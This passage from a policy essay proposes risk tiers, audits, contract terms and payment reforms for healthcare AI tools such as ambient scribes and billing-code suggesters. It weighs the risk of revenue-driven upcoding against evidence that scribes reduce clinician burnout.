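The last is scale. Suppose a scribe's settings move 2% of visits from level 3 to level 4. A clinician with 29 visits a week would bill about 28 extra level 4 visits in a 48-week year, or roughly one every 12 days, and would probably not notice. Across 1,000 clinicians, the same settings would add nearly 28,000 level 4 visits and $1.1 million at Medicare's 2026 prices. A regulator should therefore count every clinician whose software has the same settings, since each hospital sees only its own share of the extra visits.

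A hospital could keep a tool in the low tier unless someone gains by pushing its output in a particular direction and the output reaches someone who can change a patient's care or costs. If both are true, visibility and scale would decide between the middle and high tiers. This would be better than adding up points for each test, which would give a widely used transcriber points for scale even if nobody gained from its mistakes.

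For a low-tier tool, the hospital would only record the objective and check it again if the vendor changed its fees or settings. For a middle-tier tool, the vendor would disclose the objective and the hospital would audit samples of the output. Before a high-tier tool affected patients, someone would also run it on the same records with its financial settings changed, and the hospital would keep tracking care afterwards.

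### The tests applied to five tools

The table rates five typical tools. The ratings are original judgments too, and a particular product could belong in a different tier.

| Tool | Typical metric | Who gains from a push in one direction | Who acts next | What the patient can see and contest | Scale | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment scheduler | Filled slots | Usually nobody, if any patient can fill the slot | Front-desk staff | The appointment time | One clinic or system | Low |
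| Plain transcriber | Word accuracy | Nobody | The clinician who was in the room | Often the note | Every recorded visit | Low |
| Scribe with code suggestions | Time saved and revenue per visit | The clinic, and the vendor through renewals | Clinician, coder, insurer, later clinicians | The note and the bill, but not the suggestions | Many clinics with the same settings | Middle |
| Secondary-diagnosis finder | Added payment per stay | The hospital, and sometimes the vendor | A physician who can still order tests or treatment | Perhaps the final diagnosis, but not the prompt | Every inpatient | High |
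| Length-of-stay predictor | Accuracy, or days saved | The health plan | Staff who decide when to review coverage | The denial, but perhaps not the prediction | Many facilities | High |

American device law could leave all five tools outside FDA review. The scheduler would move up a tier if the clinic used it to give earlier appointments to patients whose insurers pay more, because the clinic would then gain from delaying other patients.

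The scribe is in the middle tier because the patient and the clinician know what happened at the visit and can compare it with the note. Microsoft says its Dragon Copilot scribe suggests diagnosis codes together with supporting evidence for the clinician to check. The evidence should make an unsupported code easier to reject, but it won't reveal a condition that the software left out.

The diagnosis finder's rating is the most debatable, since apparently nobody has shown that such prompts change hospital care. The rating is high because the physician can act on the prompt during the stay, while the patient may never learn about it. A finder could reasonably go in the middle tier if it ran only after discharge, or if it also covered equally dangerous diagnoses that add no payment.

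### Keeping note-writing apart from coding

A hospital could have one program write the clinical note without access to billing codes or prices, and let another propose codes only after the clinician had signed the note. Payment rules would then be less likely to influence the medical record. The separation would fail if the coding program could send the clinician requests to add billable details, or if the vendor had trained the note-writing program on notes that earned higher payments.

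A drawback of separation is that a question about a missing detail may not reach the clinician until the next day, when the patient has left and the clinician has to rely on memory. Nobody seems to have compared the two designs. A vendor could do so by running both on the same recordings and counting how many paid and unpaid conditions each documented.

A simpler safeguard is to make the clinician check the result. Dai and colleagues recommend turning off any feature that accepts suggestions automatically and requiring clinicians to actively review diagnoses and billing elements. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a guide to AI scribes, says that the provider who bills for the visit remains responsible for the content. In its example, a patient mentions being exhausted "with the kids lately", and the scribe records fatigue and stress as symptoms. The clinician who heard the remark can easily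 correct the note.

Review takes up some of the time that scribes are supposed to save. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found that high users of one scribe saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes. If checking the billing elements took 30 seconds per visit, a clinician with 20 visits a day would spend 10 of those minutes on it. Clinicians still have to read what they sign, but outside reviewers could do the more detailed checking on a sample of notes.

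### Disclosure, audits and warning signs

PHTI proposes that providers disclose when AI generated or supported the coding, so that insurers and regulators can look for patterns. A yes-or-no mark on each claim would soon be of little use, because most claims might carry it. The dates when a hospital turned on a coding feature or changed its settings would be more useful. Health plans at PHTI's workshop said coding intensity rose immediately when providers activated AI tools, and an outside researcher could use those dates to check that claim.

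Disclosure would also make it easier to compare coded severity with treatment. If diagnoses of anemia rose after a software update but iron treatment and repeat blood tests did not, the hospital would know which charts to review. The Blue Cross researchers have already made this kind of comparison.

Dai and colleagues recommend random audits of notes against audio. The samples need to be large enough, because an audit that finds no problems can be falsely reassuring. If 5% of codes are unsupported, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing none of them. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* codes contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 10% for a sample of 30 and 1% for a sample of 300.

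The audio also has to be kept long enough for someone to check it. In the six health systems in the burnout study described below, clinicians could click on part of a note to hear the matching audio, but the vendor erased the recordings and transcripts after a short grace period. A hospital could choose a random sample of visits in advance and keep only those recordings for longer, with patients' consent. Keeping any recording creates a privacy risk, which is a good reason to keep the sample small.

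Audits are the best-supported safeguard for coding tools, based on Ganju and colleagues' study of Medicare's recovery audits. But those audits compared claims with medical records, so the study doesn't show how well audits against recordings would work.

### Coding checks that can abstain

Software could also check the codes, as long as it can decline to approve a claim when evidence is missing. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, built a two-stage prototype. In the first stage, fixed rules check whether each code existed on the treatment date, whether the provider billed it too many times, and whether it conflicts with another code.

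A language model then judges whether the documentation supports each item, contradicts it, or lacks required information. If the model finds support or a contradiction, it must quote the documentation word for word. If the quotation doesn't appear in the documentation, the system discards the judgment and can't approve the claim.

Hölter and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 36 synthetic cases, using an invented fee schedule modeled on a German one. They compared the system with a single prompt that gave the model the whole task at once. A case counts as wrongly approved if the model accepted it when it should have rejected it or declined to decide.

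| Model | Correct, single prompt | Correct, two-stage check | Wrongly approved, single prompt | Wrongly approved, two-stage check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 35 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 19 | 22 | 14 | 5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32 | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 32 | 28 | 0 | 1 |

The check greatly helped the model that approved too much. But two models got fewer cases right with it, and the system sometimes rejected a correct judgment because it lacked a valid quotation. A hospital might accept that tradeoff, since a person can review cases the software leaves undecided. The study used 36 invented cases and ran each model once, so it shows only that the design can work.

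The check also depends on accurate documentation, so Vohra's claims could have passed if the phrases that the company's software allegedly inserted into the notes were quoted as support. For notes written by a scribe, the quotation should come from the recording's transcript or a laboratory result.

### Fees and contracts

A hospital can weaken a vendor's revenue objective by changing how it pays the vendor. Dai and colleagues advise clinicians to judge vendors on clinical and operational results rather than on higher visit levels or more risk-adjustment diagnoses. They also suggest that contracts let hospitals reclaim money if insurers respond to the extra coding by cutting payments, and that hospitals compare vendors' prices with those of low-cost scribes to avoid overpaying for transcription.

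The terms of a refund affect whether a vendor has a financial reason to avoid suggesting unlikely codes. Suppose a vendor earns 10% of the revenue from each code it adds. It gets $100 from a $1,000 code and returns the $100 if the insurer rejects the code. The vendor then never loses money by suggesting a code, however unlikely the diagnosis. If the rejection costs the hospital another $250 and the vendor has to pay 10% of that too, the vendor breaks even when the code has a 20% chance of being right, which is also the hospital's cutoff in the earlier example.

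A regulator could require vendors of high-tier tools to charge a flat fee, which would remove their direct share of the revenue from higher-paying codes. The hospital would still gain from those codes and might renew the contract for that reason. Nobody appears to have tested whether flat fees change what coding software suggests.

Insurers' tools need different safeguards, because insurers gain when the output leads to less payment or care. Participants in PHTI's workshop suggested that insurers give clear reasons for their decisions and monitor denials by type of service. Tracking denials this way would have exposed UnitedHealthcare's jump in nursing-facility denials. Dai and colleagues want regulators to make the criteria for downcoding public and open to appeal. For length-of-stay predictors, a regulator could also forbid insurers to discipline or reward staff based on how closely they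 match the prediction.

### Would every tool become high risk?

Almost every administrative product promises to save or earn money. If a financial benefit were enough to raise the tier, hospitals would have to audit their payroll software. Small practices would find these audits hardest, since they have no compliance staff.

The proposed rule avoids much of this by moving a tool to a higher tier only if someone gains from pushing its output in one direction and that output can affect a patient's care or costs. Two of the five tools in the table remain in the low tier. The extra checks for the other three are lighter than device approval, and a vendor could do some of them once for all its customers. A clinic with four physicians shouldn't have to test a national vendor's settings itself.

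People would still disagree about which tools the rule covers. An inventory system that orders cheaper bandages can affect patients, and someone gains from it. Regulators would have to set a cutoff, and some harmless tools would be placed in a higher risk tier than they should be.

### Can anyone verify an objective?

A vendor that tunes its scribe for revenue can say that it tunes for "completeness", and sometimes both are true. The vendor also may not know exactly what its model has learned. If the tier depended on the objective vendors declared, honest vendors would get more scrutiny than evasive ones.

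Regulators could rely more on documents that a vendor can't easily rewrite, such as fee schedules, bonus plans, and sales presentations. Examples include the records that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce in the nH Predict lawsuit and Practice Fusion's forecasts of Purdue's opioid revenue.

The tool's behavior is better evidence than either. A tester could give the tool pairs of records that are identical except for the patient's insurer. If it suggested more diagnoses when the insurer paid by diagnosis, the revenue objective would be affecting its output, whatever the vendor called it. Testers would need to keep some of the records secret so that the vendor couldn't tune the tool to pass. This method would miss a tool that tended to suggest higher codes regardless of insurer, so testers would also need to compare its suggestions with those of trained coders.

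### Is fraud law enough?

The American Hospital Association argues that providers already have legal, ethical and contractual duties to code properly, and that hospitals run robust auditing and compliance programs. Fraud law also applies to insurers. The association cites a March 2026 settlement over alleged upcoding, in which Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million, and a lawsuit that Massachusetts filed against UnitedHealthcare in May.

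The penalties for fraud are large enough to worry any hospital, and a risk tier could hardly match them. But fraud law works slowly. The whistleblower suit that led to the DxID settlement began in 2012 and ended in 2024, and Vohra settled more than ten years after it removed an option from its software. The False Claims Act also requires a false claim, so it doesn't cover a true diagnosis that drew a physician's attention away from a more serious problem that brings no payment.

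Risk tiers could make fraud law more effective. If a hospital had to audit its coding software every year and the audits kept finding unsupported codes, its managers couldn't plausibly say they didn't know. Some hospitals might respond by auditing as little as possible, so the rules would have to set the sample size and let someone other than the hospital choose the charts.

### Is payment reform the better lever?

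PHTI argued in April 2026 that payment policy is the most effective way to reduce administrative costs. Its workshop report suggests adjusting prices in the near term for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding intensity suddenly rises, and for some hospital categories where it has risen. In the longer term, insurers could revalue codes to reflect how AI changes the time and effort each service takes. Participants generally supported lowering prices, though the health plans among them would benefit directly.

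A simplified example shows how the near-term adjustment might work. A practice has 1,000 visits by returning patients, half at level 3 and half at level 4, and collects $115,400 at Medicare's 2026 prices. After it installs a scribe, the share of visits at level 4 rises to 60%, which raises revenue by $4,042. An insurer could cancel the increase by paying about 5% less for each level 4 visit, or $128.87 instead of $135.61.

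The insurer wouldn't have to decide which codes were false, and the practice would gain nothing from coding more intensively. But the cut would also apply to the 500 visits that were already at level 4. If the practice's patients really had become sicker, the cut would penalize it for treating them.

PHTI's October report extends the argument to clinical AI. *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) describes it as a roadmap covering evidence, coverage, payment and delivery. According to *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026), the report says that AI has spread fastest where it fits fee-for-service payment, mostly in administrative work. PHTI's Caroline Pearson told Owens that administrative uses "are not regulated, and they can make money". Clinical AI that might improve patients' health often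 has no comparable way to pay for itself.

PHTI is probably right about spending. No safeguard for an individual tool has had a measured effect as large as the apparent savings from Medicare's new payment model for private plans. Hannah Neprash says in her NIHCM interview that payers already have ways to combat upcoding. Clinicians may dislike them, she says, but the alternative may be to pass the cost on to consumers and taxpayers.

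Price cuts are less certain to protect patients. If Medicare halves every price difference, a diagnosis finder that ranks its messages by added payment will earn the hospital less per message, but the ranking will stay the same, so the physician will still see the best-paid diagnosis first.

Other payment models can also reverse the objective without removing it. A fixed payment per member removes a health plan's reason to want more visits, but Medicare Advantage plans still gain from shorter nursing-facility stays and added diagnoses. Owens reports that PHTI found no single payment model that suits every use of AI. PHTI also concluded that fixed and performance-based payments do too little to encourage the upfront investment clinical AI needs.

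Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) recommends payments that lower costs, depend on outcomes, and adapt as evidence accumulates. Paying for outcomes could reward a tool that helps patients directly. But if insurers adjusted the outcomes for recorded diagnoses, as some hospital quality scores do, someone would still have to check the coding software.

A government could adopt both payment reform and risk tiers, since they address different problems. Payment reform can limit what everyone pays for higher coding, while checks on a tool can reveal whose care it affects. Checks may also be quicker to introduce, because a hospital can write one into its next contract without waiting for Medicare to revalue a code.

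### What would delay cost?

Extra checks could delay tools that clinicians want. Supporters often cite a figure from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025), a survey of clinicians at six American health systems before and after 30 days with the Abridge scribe. Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, and severe burnout from 18.4% to 12.2%. Clinicians also reported spending about 54 fewer minutes a week on notes after hours and paying much closer attention to patients.

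If the scribe caused the whole drop, a three-month delay for 1,000 similar clinicians would leave about 131 of them burned out for three months longer. Patients might suffer too. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026) cites a survey of more than 6,500 physicians in which those with burnout had more than twice the risk of a recent significant medical error. The survey doesn't show that burnout caused the errors, but it is a good reason to consider possible harm to patients when weighing a delay.

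The drop in burnout is uncertain, however, because the study had no control group. The clinicians volunteered, and people who sign up when they are exhausted may feel better a month later anyway. Only 60% completed both surveys, and the burnout result rests on 186 people. The surveys weren't anonymous, and Abridge sent them out at five of the six systems, though the Yale researchers who did the analysis took no money from the company.

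*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) pooled three before-and-after studies and found 53% lower odds of burnout with scribes, which it rated as low-certainty evidence. Its prediction for a new clinic ranged from 94% lower odds to almost four times higher.

Randomized trials, which are more reliable, also suggest a benefit. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that one scribe cut documentation time by nearly 10% and that both may have reduced burnout. Sucharitrak reports that physicians in that trial also had to correct some clinically significant errors.

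Another randomized trial, which introduced scribes to different groups at different times, found that they reduced work exhaustion and saved about 22 minutes a day. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the diagnosis codes used for billing also became more accurate. A rule that discouraged all scribes could therefore make some bills less accurate.

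Although other studies found less burnout, the medical group whose physicians saved 13.6 minutes a day saw no significant change. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating these tools, concludes that the benefits are real but smaller and more variable than the first reports suggested.

A hospital could avoid most of the delay by reviewing the coding features separately. Olson and colleagues measured the effect of having a scribe draft notes, so the hospital could start with that function and leave the code suggestions off until someone had checked them. The review would then delay the added revenue but not the help clinicians get with their notes.

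That might still be a problem for a clinic that counts on the revenue to cover its subscription. Dai and colleagues note that nobody pays providers directly for using a scribe, so accurate coding helps keep the tools affordable. But cheaper products exist, including Doximity's free scribe, and a clinic could use one to reduce its paperwork without needing higher codes to cover the cost.
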